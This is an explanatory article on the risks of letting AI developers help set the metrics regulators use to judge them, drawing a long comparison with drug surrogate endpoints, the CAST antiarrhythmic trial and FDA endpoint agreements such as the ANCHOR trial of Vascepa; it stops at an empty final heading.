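# Risks of letting AI developers co-design the metrics by which regulators judge them

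## What are endpoints, surrogates and co-designed metrics?

A co-designed metric is a measure, threshold or test procedure that the company being judged helped to set. For example, a drug company and its regulator may agree, before a trial begins, that a marker in patients' blood will determine whether a new drug reaches the market. Similarly, an AI developer and its regulator may agree that a model's score on a test will determine whether the model needs restrictions.

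These agreements help both sides, because the company knows what it has to show and the regulator knows what evidence will arrive. But the blood marker matters only because it should track whether patients live longer, and the test score only because it should track whether the model will help someone do serious damage. A metric drifts when it tracks the harm less closely, and a company can then keep passing while the harm gets worse. Drug regulators have faced this problem for decades. In one well-known case, drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats as intended but raised deaths among the heart patients who took them. The question is whether AI regulation faces the same danger, and whether developers' help in setting the metrics adds to it.

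### Endpoints and surrogates

The sponsor of a drug trial is the company or body that runs it and seeks approval. The endpoint is the outcome that the trial measures to decide whether the treatment worked. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a joint glossary of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the National Institutes of Health, requires a precise endpoint to specify what investigators assess, when, with which tools, and how they combine several readings from one patient. For example, "fewer strokes" is too loose, but "a first stroke within five years of joining the trial, visible on a brain scan" would do.

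A clinical outcome, such as a stroke, concerns how a patient feels, functions or survives. Treatment aims to improve clinical outcomes, but they can take years to appear, and a trial of a blood-pressure drug may need thousands of patients before enough strokes occur to show a difference between the treated and untreated groups. Sponsors therefore measure blood pressure instead, as a surrogate endpoint, or surrogate. A surrogate is a marker that stands in for a clinical outcome because researchers expect it to predict the treatment's effect on that outcome.

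FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development* explains that FDA accepts this substitution because many trials, with a range of drugs, have shown that lowering systolic pressure (the higher number in a reading) reduces the risk of stroke. The range matters because if only one drug had ever lowered both, the benefit might have come from some other property of that drug.

FDA calls a surrogate with this much support "validated". A "reasonably likely" surrogate has a strong biological or epidemiological rationale but too little trial data to be validated. For serious diseases, a sponsor can use one to obtain accelerated approval, but must then run further trials to confirm the benefit. Surrogates are common, and FDA based 45% of its new drug approvals between 2010 and 2012 on one. Other familiar examples are cholesterol levels and the size of a tumor on a scan. FDA's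 public list now has more than 200 surrogates, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope*.

Even a validated surrogate can mislead. The FDA's plain-language guide *Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* warns that some therapies improved a validated surrogate in one setting and then proved useless or harmful in another, usually because they had effects that the surrogate did not capture. For example, blood pressure readings would not show that a drug was damaging the liver.

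### Evaluations, benchmarks and thresholds

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. A threshold is the score or finding at which a rule, restriction or duty applies. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have the most at stake.

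In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues show how much work an evaluation can involve, using the worry that a model could help a novice in biology engineer a dangerous pathogen. The evaluation's developers might collect questions from specialists, write prompts that bring out the model's full ability, and try to get around the model's safeguards. If they use the same questions and scoring for every model, they have a benchmark. If a regulator then requires extra safeguards before release for any model above a certain score, that score is a threshold.

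The score plays the role that blood pressure played in the drug trial. No regulator wants to wait for an engineered outbreak, so a set of questions about laboratory methods stands in for one. But the score lacks the long run of trials that tied blood pressure to strokes. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 AI safety benchmarks, illustrates the problem with a simpler measure, noting that halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm it does. FDA has a third label, the "candidate" surrogate, for a marker whose ability to predict benefit is still under study. That seems the closest match for a new AI safety score.

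### Five decisions inside a metric

An agreement on "the metric" sounds like a single choice. It contains at least five, which the two running examples make concrete.

| Decision | Blood-pressure drug | Pathogen test |
|---|---|---|
| Which harm counts | Strokes alone, or also heart attacks and side effects | Help to novices alone, or also help to trained biologists |
| Which measure stands for it | Systolic blood pressure | Share of specialist questions the model answers correctly |
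| How testers run the test | Dose, length of trial, choice of patients | Prompts, number of attempts, safeguards on or off |
| Where the threshold lies | The fall in pressure that counts as success | The score that triggers extra safeguards |
| Who reads the result | The sponsor, the regulator or an outside panel | The developer, a government institute or an outside evaluator |

The choice of harm is the least technical of these and the easiest to miss. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) give an example from car safety in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*. A car's "crashworthiness" at first concerned only the safety of the people inside it, and Europe later widened the idea to cover pedestrians and cyclists. Under the narrower idea, a car that protected its passengers could do well even if it was dangerous to the people it hit.

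They also show how one harm can call for several measures. In the case of misinformation, researchers can check a model's output for factual errors and run experiments with human subjects to test whether people believe them. Whether the errors spread depends on the wider systems that carry them. Counting errors is probably the easiest of these measures, but it is also the furthest from the harm, so a developer who proposed it alone could be measuring the wrong thing accurately.

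Procedural choices that seem minor can determine the result of a test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a test of 520 prompts and a model that does harm one percent of the time. If the prompts are independent, the chance that the model gets through without a harmful answer is $0.99^{520}$, or about 0.5%. If the test has only 50 prompts but the same harm, measure and threshold (no harmful answers), the chance rises to $0.99^{50}$, or about 60%.

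Interpreting the result also takes judgment. Thurnherr and colleagues note that an accurate interpretation can require extensive knowledge of how the evaluation came about, which gives whoever built it an advantage in disputes over a borderline score. The decisions also change over time. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) points out that the organisation that maintains a set of tests chooses the weights, adjusts the difficulty and decides when to retire a benchmark.

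A company may take part in any of the five decisions, and its absence from one reveals little about whether it took part in the others. For example, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that under the US government's 2026 framework for testing models' cyber capabilities, the director of the National Security Agency sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it. That does not establish who helped to devise the tests.

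Co-design also varies in how much power it gives the company. The company may only comment on a draft, giving the regulator information it can ignore, or it may hold a veto, which lets it block any measure it expects to fail. Writing the first draft or supplying the test questions falls in between. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) describes how, in US drug and device regulation, developers carry out their tests under a protocol that the FDA has to approve. The company may therefore propose a great deal, but the agency holds the veto.

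Comments can still be influential. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) write in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which industry helped to draft, grew weaker at each stage until its protections for human rights became optional. This suggests that comments may have influenced the code, but it does not by itself establish whose comments, if anyone's, caused the changes.

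### Why regulators ask for help, and what it costs

Thurnherr and colleagues observe that the private sector holds much of the expertise and data that evaluations require. Similarly, the Ada Lovelace Institute found that the FDA sometimes needs industry's expertise in new areas that don't yet have clear benchmarks. Access is also an obstacle, because some methods of drawing out a model's abilities need repeated adjustment on that particular model, and developers are reluctant to give outsiders access to an unreleased one for fear of losing trade secrets. Where a serious harm could arrive soon and no adequate test exists, Thurnherr and colleagues would have whoever can create one fastest do so, which may well be the developer.

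These needs can shrink. A public body with enough money can build its own expertise, and outside testers can test a model on the developer's servers without taking it away. So regulators depend on companies partly because of what governments choose to fund.

Co-designing metrics creates a conflict of interest because the company that knows most about the product also gains most if it passes. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) compares a developer that evaluates its own model to a company that audits its own accounts, and adds that regulators can demand an evaluation but rarely have the expertise to design its criteria. The paper uses the comparison to support its own method, which relies on independent professionals, but the point about incentives does not depend on that method. Even without bad faith, an engineer who believes that a model is safe may well find a test that it passes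 more sensible than one that it fails.

Self-interest can lead developers to favor strict standards as well as lenient ones. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), technology companies often promote standards that mirror their own internal practices, knowing that rivals with other designs or fewer resources will struggle to comply. Such a standard could be strict and still miss the harm. Handing the work to an outside firm still leaves a conflict of interest, because an evaluator that depends on developers for its next contract has a reason to keep them happy. Thurnherr and colleagues think the danger depends on how serious the risk is and whether anyone outside the company can verify the evaluation.

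### Regulatory capture

People usually fear that this conflict will lead to regulatory capture. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines capture as the repeated diversion of regulation from the public interest to the interests of the regulated industry, through the intent and action of that industry. Capture comes in degrees. It is weak when the public still gains something from the regulation, and strong when the public would be better off scrapping or replacing it.

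The requirement of intent is strict. A rule that suits an industry is not enough to show capture, because the fit could result from mistakes or coincidence. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, use a looser test, which requires only that industry's influence on policymakers lead to an outcome against the public interest. They stress that some industry participation is inevitable and desirable. In early 2024 they held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, none of whom was then affiliated with a company that develops general-purpose models. Most did not think that US policy on such models had been captured, though many disliked how much influence industry had.

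That answer is almost three years old, and the later evidence does not replace it. Birhane and colleagues identified 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. They regard the situation as an emergency, but they also state that their study does not measure the extent of capture. Their count also depends on what journalists chose to cover.

Capture and drift are separate problems for co-designed metrics, and evidence of one does not prove the other. A metric can drift even when everyone who chose it acted honestly, as sincere researchers have found with surrogates. A company can also capture a regulator without changing the metric, for example by winning an exemption from an accurate test.

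### What the comparison with medicine can show

Medicine is a useful comparison because it has documented cases of surrogates failing. In some trials, researchers measured the surrogate, then counted the strokes or deaths, and found that the surrogate did not track them. They could then work out why, for instance because a drug affected the body in a way that the marker did not capture. Anyone examining an AI test can look for similar effects that the test misses.

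The rate at which surrogates mislead in medicine cannot show how often AI benchmarks do, because AI models differ from drugs in ways that affect that rate. Doctors sometimes prescribe a drug for a purpose its maker never intended, but developers build generative AI to be open-ended from the start, which Weidinger and colleagues argue makes it hard to say precisely what a test should measure. The same input can also produce different outputs, and long relationships between people and chatbots may create risks that change over time. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that the FDA, by contrast, mostly assesses a device's safety and efficacy in narrow contexts.

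The harms differ too. Deaths in a drug trial are easy to count, and nobody disputes that they are bad. Some AI harms are disputed, and others, such as an engineered pandemic, are too rare to provide enough cases for checking a score. These differences give some reason to expect AI measures to fail more often than medical ones. But AI testing also has an advantage, because testers can put a model through thousands of trials without endangering a patient.

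A history of failures does not make testing worthless. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recounts that early drug approvals treated the absence of observed harm in small trials as evidence of safety, and that disasters followed, including thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. Medicine responded by requiring trials large enough to detect an effect, with plans recorded before they began.

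## How did antiarrhythmic drugs pass their test and raise deaths?

Each heartbeat normally begins with an electrical signal in the upper part of the heart, which then spreads to the ventricles, the two lower chambers that pump blood out of the heart. Sometimes a patch of muscle in a ventricle fires early and causes an extra beat. These premature ventricular beats are common, and many people never notice them. But in the 1970s and 1980s, cardiologists found that heart attack survivors who had many of them were more likely than other survivors to die suddenly.

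Encainide and flecainide, two drugs for abnormal heart rhythms, suppressed premature beats very effectively, and the FDA approved both on that evidence. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) later found that heart attack survivors who took them died at more than twice the rate of those who took a placebo.

### Why suppressing the beats seemed certain to help

Sudden death after a heart attack often comes from ventricular fibrillation, in which the ventricles quiver instead of pumping. Cardiologists believed that a premature beat could start fibrillation if it reached damaged muscle at the wrong moment. They reasoned that a drug that stopped these beats should prevent some of the deaths. Bernard Lown, a Harvard cardiologist, presented this argument at a national meeting of cardiologists in 1978.

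Cardiologists knew that premature beats might be only a sign of a badly damaged heart, in which case a drug would remove the sign and leave the damage, but they had evidence against this. *The Fundamental Antagonism* (Holman, 2015), a philosophy dissertation that reconstructs the episode, cites studies in which premature beats predicted death even after researchers adjusted for heart damage. Recordings from patients who died while wearing portable heart monitors also showed that a premature beat occasionally set off a fast, erratic rhythm, and that such a rhythm led to fibrillation in about 80% of these deaths. In the laboratory, the drugs often kept electrical stimulation from setting off the fast rhythm.

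There was evidence for each step in the reasoning, but nobody had shown that patients on the drugs lived longer. Beta blockers, an older type of heart drug, did reduce deaths, but the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) explains in *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)* that it was unclear whether they did so by steadying the rhythm or in some other way. The first systematic review of the antiarrhythmic trials, in 1983, found no evidence that the drugs lowered death rates, according to Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack*. Those trials were small, so supporters of the drugs could call the results inconclusive.

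Studies in the early 1980s found that antiarrhythmic drugs worsened heart rhythm in roughly 11% of patients, sometimes causing a cardiac arrest that was unusually hard to reverse. Lown himself thought only a minority of patients with premature beats needed treatment.

### What the FDA approved, and on what evidence

The evidence for encainide, which Bristol-Myers sold as Enkaid, came from four trials with about 450 patients in total. *B-M's Enkaid Should Be Approved for Symptomatic Ventricular Arrhythmias*, the trade newsletter Pink Sheet's report on the FDA advisory committee's meeting, describes one of them. Bristol-Myers randomly assigned 125 patients to one of three doses or a placebo for two weeks. By day 14, the median patient on the highest dose had 86% fewer premature beats, while the median patient on placebo had 11% more.

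These effects were large, and the committee unanimously recommended approving encainide for symptomatic ventricular arrhythmias, meaning abnormal rhythms that patients could feel. It refused to recommend two wider uses Bristol-Myers wanted. For malignant arrhythmias, the most dangerous kind, the company had data on 463 patients, but only 18 had both a malignant arrhythmia and monitor recordings from before and after treatment. The FDA approved encainide in December 1986.

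The FDA had approved flecainide, which 3M's Riker division sold as Tambocor, a year or two earlier. The same committee had recommended it for "symptomatic ventricular arrhythmias", according to Pink Sheet's *Riker's Tambocor (flecainide)*. At a 1991 congressional hearing, the FDA's Robert Temple confirmed that the approvals of both drugs included arrhythmias that were not life-threatening.

Neither approval rested on proof that the drug prevented death. A drug that relieved distressing palpitations might be worth taking even if it did not prolong life, but counting abnormal beats does not measure relief either. Pink Sheet reported that when the committee reviewed a third company's drug, propafenone, it accepted that the drug suppressed arrhythmias but asked for more data on whether it prevented symptoms.

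Doctors also prescribed the drugs to people with no symptoms, hoping to prevent sudden death. Those patients could benefit only if reducing premature beats also reduced deaths.

### How far did the companies shape the measure?

The main evidence that companies influenced the choice of endpoint concerns a conference on how the FDA should evaluate antiarrhythmic drugs. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, write that drug manufacturers convened the conference and arranged for the cardiologist Joel Morganroth to chair it. One speaker argued that measuring the prevention of cardiac death would be "unreasonably expensive" and that arrhythmia suppression could serve as a surrogate. Another criticized Lown's system for identifying high-risk patients. Researchers with other views attended but did not present.

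Leefmann (2021), in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, gives the FDA a larger role. In Leefmann's account, the agency and the companies organized the conference together, and members of the FDA's heart-drug division sat on the expert panel. Several FDA staff acknowledged that suppressing premature beats did not guarantee a benefit, but the agency accepted it as a surrogate anyway. These accounts do not corroborate each other, because Leefmann relies on Holman, who draws heavily on Thomas Moore's critical book *Deadly Medicine* (1995).

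On Holman and Bruner's account, companies funded researchers who already favored arrhythmia suppression as a measure, so they did not have to change anyone's mind. Morganroth was using the measure by 1978, and his views stayed the same after he began working with industry. The funding helped these researchers publish more, organize symposia and join FDA panels. Winkle, a Stanford cardiologist, had also favored the measure at first. But after one patient on encainide developed a fast rhythm that resisted treatment, Winkle reviewed 140 other cases and found 10 more serious incidents. Three journals rejected the resulting paper before a fourth published it, and companies stopped offering Winkle research contracts.

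Other evidence suggests that the belief was widespread. Researchers without industry funding used the same measure, and the FDA's committee applied it to several companies' drugs. The agency was also open to alternatives. Pink Sheet reported that the FDA held a workshop with the National Institutes of Health and Vanderbilt University on whether to require tests in which doctors try to provoke an arrhythmia with electrical stimulation. Such tests are more demanding than counting beats, but they still do not measure survival.

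So it seems unlikely that the companies talked a reluctant FDA into accepting the surrogate, though they probably made an existing belief in it look more settled than it was. At one FDA panel on flecainide, Bertram Pitt, a researcher with 3M funding, asked what would happen if later studies showed that far more people died on the drug. Morganroth replied that this was a decision for when those studies were done.

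The companies' influence is easier to document in the case of the label, the official statement of which patients a drug is for. According to Holman, the FDA at first intended to approve flecainide for a narrower group, and 3M persuaded it to widen the label. Treating only the severe cases that Lown had in mind would have excluded nearly 85% of the patients manufacturers hoped to sell to. An internal 3M memo, which Holman quotes from Moore's book, called the narrow label the "worst case scenario" and tied the wider one to the company's financial projections. However, the FDA's own advisers had also recommended fairly broad use.

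The broad label then made the drugs' marketing hard to control. According to Pink Sheet's report on documents from the 1991 hearing, FDA reviewers objected to Bristol-Myers' brochure for encainide, and one called it "totally unbalanced and unacceptable". When the company asked what would happen if it used the brochure anyway, FDA staff replied that the agency could seize the drug but probably would not. Temple later told Congress that the FDA had approved the use it thought the advertising overemphasized.

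### How CAST tested the belief

The NHLBI, a public research institute, funded CAST to test whether suppressing premature beats after a heart attack reduced deaths. A pilot study began in 1982, and the main trial started in 1987 with encainide, flecainide and moricizine. Some ethicists objected to giving half the patients a placebo, because doctors already regarded the drugs as treatment.

According to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, the trial enrolled patients who had suffered a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six premature heartbeats an hour. They had few or no symptoms, and the investigators excluded anyone whose arrhythmia caused fainting or near-fainting.

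In a run-in phase before randomization, every patient took one or more of the drugs while doctors used a portable monitor to check whether a drug suppressed the patient's arrhythmia. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 patients had entered this phase by the end of March 1989, and 1,727 of them (75%) had responded to a drug and gone on to the main trial. The investigators then randomly assigned each of these patients to the drug that had worked for them or to a matching placebo.

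This design favored the drugs, because the main trial included only patients whose premature beats a drug had already suppressed. If patients on the drugs did no better than patients on placebo, nobody could blame a failure to suppress the beats. The run-in also removed some of the harm from the comparison. Holman notes that 41 of the first 91 deaths occurred during this phase, when there was no placebo group, and the investigators left them out of the analysis.

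The investigators planned a one-sided test, which would check whether the drugs reduced deaths but not whether they increased them. Few cardiologists thought harm was a serious possibility. When the committee monitoring the results first saw a large gap in deaths, it did not know which group was which. It then learned that more patients were dying on encainide and flecainide, and the investigators stopped that part of the trial in April 1989.

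### What CAST found

In the final analysis, after a mean follow-up of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, against 26 of the 743 on placebo, as NEJM Journal Watch reported. The two risks of death were:

$$\frac{63}{755} \approx 8.3\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{26}{743} \approx 3.5\%$$

The first risk is about 2.4 times the second. The difference is 4.8 extra deaths per 100 patients, or one for about every 21 people treated ($1/0.048 \approx 21$).

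| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

Most of the excess deaths were from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. If the drugs had no effect, the chance of a gap this large in arrhythmic deaths would be about 4 in 10,000.

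CAST continued as CAST-II with moricizine alone, because the early results had not shown the same harm from it. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) explains that the investigators changed the design to enroll patients with weaker hearts and more recent heart attacks, who were more likely to have serious arrhythmias. They also added a placebo group to the first two weeks of treatment, which had lacked one in the original trial.

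That change exposed a new danger in those two weeks, when 17 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 in the comparison group. In the longer phase, 49 patients on moricizine and 42 on placebo died or had a cardiac arrest from arrhythmia, a difference that could easily be due to chance, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010). The investigators stopped CAST-II early because of the deaths in the first two weeks and because moricizine had little prospect of showing a long-term benefit.

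### Why the drugs killed patients

The investigators reported in their final analysis that they did not know how the drugs raised deaths. The most common explanation is that the same action that prevents premature beats can also make a fatal arrhythmia more likely. The drugs block the channels through which sodium enters heart muscle cells, which slows the electrical signal that makes the muscle contract. This can quiet a patch of muscle that fires early. But in a heart with scars or a poor blood supply, a slow signal can also travel around a damaged area and return to muscle that has had time to recover, making it contract again. If the signal keeps circling, it can cause the fast rhythm that leads to fibrillation.

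Doctors knew that antiarrhythmic drugs could cause arrhythmias, but they expected the danger to appear soon after treatment began. Pratt and Moye (1990), in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, point out that the excess deaths in CAST continued throughout the trial. One possible reason is that the drugs became most dangerous when a patient's heart lost some of its blood supply, which could happen at any time.

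The drugs also seem to have contributed to the other heart deaths. They can weaken the heart's contractions, and 11 patients on the drugs died of shock after a new heart attack, compared with 3 on placebo. The two groups had similar numbers of nonfatal heart attacks, fainting episodes and other nonfatal events. The drugs may therefore have mainly made heart attacks harder to survive, but the numbers are too small to be sure.

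The danger also depended on the patient. Doctors still use flecainide for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm in the heart's upper chambers, mostly in people without other heart disease. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, accepts the official warning against using the drug in patients with a past heart attack and a weakened heart. But it argues that doctors have wrongly extended CAST's result to heart conditions the trial did not study.

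### How many people died?

Nobody counted the deaths outside the trial, and estimates vary widely. At the 1991 hearing, Representative Ted Weiss cited a figure of up to 3,000 deaths among patients who took encainide or flecainide for non-life-threatening arrhythmias. The figure came from an informal survey of cardiologists. Moore's *Deadly Medicine* claimed that antiarrhythmic drugs killed more than 50,000 people over two years. Later writers often give 50,000 as a yearly figure, and Holman reports estimates of 240,000 to 700,000 for the whole decade.

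The larger figures depend on applying trial results to everyone who took the drugs. Maloney (1989) reports the manufacturers' estimate that more than 200,000 Americans were taking encainide or flecainide when the CAST results came out. If they had all faced the same extra risk as the CAST patients, the drugs would have caused about 9,600 deaths over 10 months ($200{,}000 \times 0.048$). But many had not recently had a heart attack, and their risk may have been quite different.

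An estimate of 50,000 deaths a year has to include the older drugs. Encainide and flecainide had at most 20% of the market, so the total number of patients might have been around a million. Multiplying a million by the same extra risk gives about 48,000 deaths in 10 months. This is a rough calculation, and it assumes that the older drugs were as dangerous as encainide and flecainide, an assumption CAST did not test.

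Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997), in *Impact of the Food and Drug Administration Approval of Flecainide and Encainide*, looked for the extra deaths in national statistics. The US death rate from coronary artery disease fell steadily from 126 per 100,000 people in 1985 to 110 in 1988, when sales of the new drugs were near their peak, and 103 in 1990. They concluded that the data ruled out an extra 6,000 to 25,000 deaths a year. Pratt was not neutral, since he had chaired the FDA's heart-drug committee in 1989, but anyone can check the death rates.

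This is strong evidence that the new drugs did not add tens of thousands of deaths a year. In a country of about 245 million people, 25,000 extra deaths would have raised the rate by about 10 per 100,000, but 3,000 would have raised it by only about 1, which would be hard to detect. The statistics are also weaker evidence about the older drugs. Anderson and colleagues found that total sales of this class of drugs fell slightly in the two years before CAST, which suggests that the new drugs mostly replaced old ones. If the old drugs were equally dangerous, the switch would not have changed the death rate. A toll in the thousands therefore seems plausible, while 50,000 a year depends on an unconfirmed assumption about the older drugs.

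### What exposed the failure

Pratt and Moye report that the manufacturers' databases covered more than 3,000 patients on the two drugs but showed no sign of the danger that CAST found in about 750 patients. Heart patients often die of their disease, so a death on the drug did not look suspicious by itself. Holman adds that when industry-funded experts reviewed deaths among patients on flecainide, they tended to blame the drug only if they could find no other cause.

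More studies of the same kind would not have helped. After encainide's approval, Bristol-Myers recruited 191 doctors for a study that gave them experience with the drug but had no control group. The company had little commercial reason to pay for a long trial that might show its drug did not save lives.

After CAST, the FDA restricted both drugs to life-threatening arrhythmias, and Bristol-Myers announced in September 1991 that it would stop selling encainide through ordinary channels. The trial succeeded because it compared the drugs with a placebo and counted deaths, and because a public institute paid for it. Its success did not come from excluding industry-funded researchers, since many of those who led CAST had received industry funding, according to Holman and Bruner.

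## How do drug companies and regulators agree on endpoints?

The FDA's acceptance of premature heartbeats as a surrogate grew out of conferences and committee meetings in the 1980s. US law now provides a more formal procedure, in which a company can ask for a meeting about whether the FDA will accept an endpoint, get the answer in writing and, in some cases, hold the agency to it.

The company usually proposes the endpoint, and the FDA decides whether to accept it. The FDA's decision is more binding at some steps of the process than at others.

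| Step | Who proposes | Who decides | Written record | Public access | What binds the FDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting before the decisive trials | Sponsor | FDA review staff | FDA minutes | Usually none until after approval | Advice only, unless a formal agreement follows |
| Meeting about a new surrogate | Sponsor, with early human data | FDA review staff | FDA minutes or written reply | Usually none until after approval | Advice only |
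| Special protocol assessment | Sponsor, with a full trial protocol | FDA review division | FDA letter | None unless the sponsor discloses it | The agreed design, with a legal exit |
| Accelerated approval | Usually the sponsor | FDA | Approval letter listing the required trials | Yes | Approval stands unless the FDA withdraws it |
| Table of surrogates | FDA, from past approvals and its own guidance | FDA | The table | Yes | Nothing |

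### Meetings before the decisive trials

Drug trials usually run in three phases. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, phase 2 tests for early signs that the drug works, and phase 3 provides the main evidence for approval. The most important discussion of endpoints therefore tends to come at the end of phase 2.

FDA (2026) sets out the procedure in its guidance on formal meetings. The sponsor asks for the meeting and sends a package describing the planned phase 3 trials, including the patients, the dose, the control group and the primary endpoint, which is the measure used to judge whether the trial succeeded. FDA staff agree on their answers among themselves and send them to the sponsor at least five days before the meeting. If the sponsor finds the answers clear enough, it can ask to cancel the meeting.

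An FDA employee chairs the meeting, and the agency forbids recordings. The sponsor generally summarizes what the two sides have agreed, but the official record is the FDA's minutes, which the agency issues within 30 days. If the sponsor disputes the minutes, the FDA decides whether to amend them. The agency may publish a redacted version after it approves the drug. By then the trials are over, so it is too late for an independent scientist to suggest a better endpoint.

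These discussions are routine. BIO (2025), a trade group for biotechnology companies, reports that the FDA held more than 4,000 formal meetings of all types with drug companies in fiscal year 2023.

### Meetings about new surrogates

A sponsor can request a separate meeting about a surrogate that has never been the main basis for approving a drug for the use in question. The FDA requires the sponsor to send all its background material with the request, including early human data showing that the drug changes the surrogate at a dose patients seem to tolerate. According to the FDA's *OTP Type C Meetings to Discuss New Surrogate Endpoint(s)*, the agency answers the request within 21 days and schedules the meeting within 75. In the hour-long meeting, staff discuss whether the surrogate could serve as a primary endpoint and what evidence is missing. The sponsor may have to do more research before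 the FDA will accept it.

The human data required for the meeting concern only the drug's effect on the marker. Encainide's makers could easily have met that requirement, because the drug suppressed premature beats very well. It is harder to establish whether changing the marker helps patients, and the sponsor may supply much of the evidence on that too.

The FDA also has a public route, the Biomarker Qualification Program, which evaluates markers for any company to use. Friends of Cancer Research's *Meeting Recap*, an advocacy group's account of a February 2026 conference, reports that only about 13% to 16% of accepted projects had reached qualification. Michael Montalto of the drug company Amgen said that the program had no dedicated funding and that projects often took five years. John Stone, of the lobbying firm BGR Group, said that companies have less reason to invest in a marker when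 their competitors can use it too. A private meeting lets a company avoid sharing its marker with competitors, but fewer people examine the evidence.

### The special protocol assessment

A sponsor that wants a firmer commitment can apply for a special protocol assessment, a written agreement in which the FDA accepts a trial's design and endpoint before the trial starts. According to FDA's *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018), the sponsor submits a complete protocol with specific questions, usually after an end-of-phase-2 meeting, and the FDA aims to reply within 45 days. Its reviewers concentrate on critical elements such as who can join the trial, the dose, the endpoints and the planned analysis. They sometimes consult outside advisers, generally in private.

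The FDA then sends a letter recording what it accepts and what it does not. If the two sides disagree, the sponsor can revise the protocol, ask for another meeting or run the trial anyway. An agreement does not guarantee approval, because the drug may be unsafe or the results may be too weak. It still helps the sponsor, because the FDA cannot freely reject the endpoint after the sponsor has spent money on the trial.

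The FDA can still depart from the agreement after testing begins. Under the U.S. Code (2020), the terms can change if the sponsor consents in writing, or if the director of the FDA's reviewing division identifies "a substantial scientific issue essential to determining the safety or effectiveness of the drug" that came to light after testing began. In the second case, the director must explain the decision in writing and offer the sponsor a meeting.

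The FDA interprets this clause broadly. Its examples include data that cast doubt on the endpoint, new safety concerns, a change in how doctors understand the disease, and false or missing information from the sponsor. The agency also says a better understanding of existing evidence can be enough. The commitment it made to industry in user-fee negotiations sounds narrower, since it mentions only public health concerns unrecognized at the time of the agreement.

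The FDA's drug center issued more than 1,000 of these agreements between 1997 and 2016 and rescinded less than 1% of them. The agency credits its careful reviews, but the low rate does not show that the endpoints in the other agreements were sound. The FDA has a reason to rescind an agreement only when someone produces evidence against its endpoint, and for many surrogates nobody has run a trial that could provide that evidence.

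### ANCHOR: an agreement the FDA left

The exit clause hurt Amarin, a small drug company. Its drug Vascepa contains a purified fatty acid from fish oil and lowers triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. People with high triglycerides have more heart attacks, so lowering triglycerides seemed likely to prevent some heart attacks.

In 2009 the FDA signed a special protocol assessment for ANCHOR, a trial of Vascepa in patients already taking statins, the standard cholesterol-lowering drugs. The patients' triglycerides were between 200 and 499 milligrams per deciliter, which is high but not extreme. The primary endpoint was the change in triglycerides after 12 weeks, compared with placebo. In 2011 Amarin reported that the trial had met that endpoint.

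Meanwhile, the evidence for the surrogate was getting weaker. Between 2010 and 2013, three large trials (ACCORD-Lipid, AIM-HIGH and HPS2-THRIVE) reported results for patients who took a statin with either a fibrate or niacin, two older treatments that lower triglycerides. Overall, these patients did not have significantly fewer major cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes, than patients who took a statin without them. This evidence was indirect, since none of the trials tested Vascepa and most of the patients had lower triglycerides than ANCHOR required. But it was still relevant, because the surrogate depended on lower triglycerides being good for the heart, whichever drug lowered them.

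In October 2013 the FDA's outside advisers voted 9–2 against letting Amarin market Vascepa to patients like those in ANCHOR until it had finished REDUCE-IT, according to BioCentury's *FDA says Amarin's ANCHOR endpoint no longer sufficient* (2013). REDUCE-IT was a longer trial that counted heart attacks, strokes, cardiovascular deaths and related events. Later that month the FDA revoked the agreement. It no longer considered a fall in triglycerides enough to show that a drug reduced cardiovascular risk in these patients. Amarin's shares fell 15% in after-hours trading when the company disclosed the decision.

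Amarin first asked the same FDA division to reconsider. According to BioSpace's *Amarin Corporation PLC Takes Another Fall As FDA Won’t Reinstate SPA*, the division replied that the company's evidence justified testing Vascepa in REDUCE-IT, but that studies of other treatments did not support approval based on triglycerides. Amarin appealed within the FDA in January 2014 and lost. It then appealed to the next level, the FDA's Office of New Drugs, which also turned it down, according to BioCentury's *Vascepa icosapent ethyl regulatory update*. By September, Pink Sheet's *Amarin Adrift* predicted that the FDA would refuse the application itself, which it did in 2015.

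The FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* still lists triglycerides for patients with severely high levels, for whom a major danger is inflammation of the pancreas. A marker can therefore be acceptable for one harm and one group of patients but not for another.

### REDUCE-IT and the dispute over its placebo

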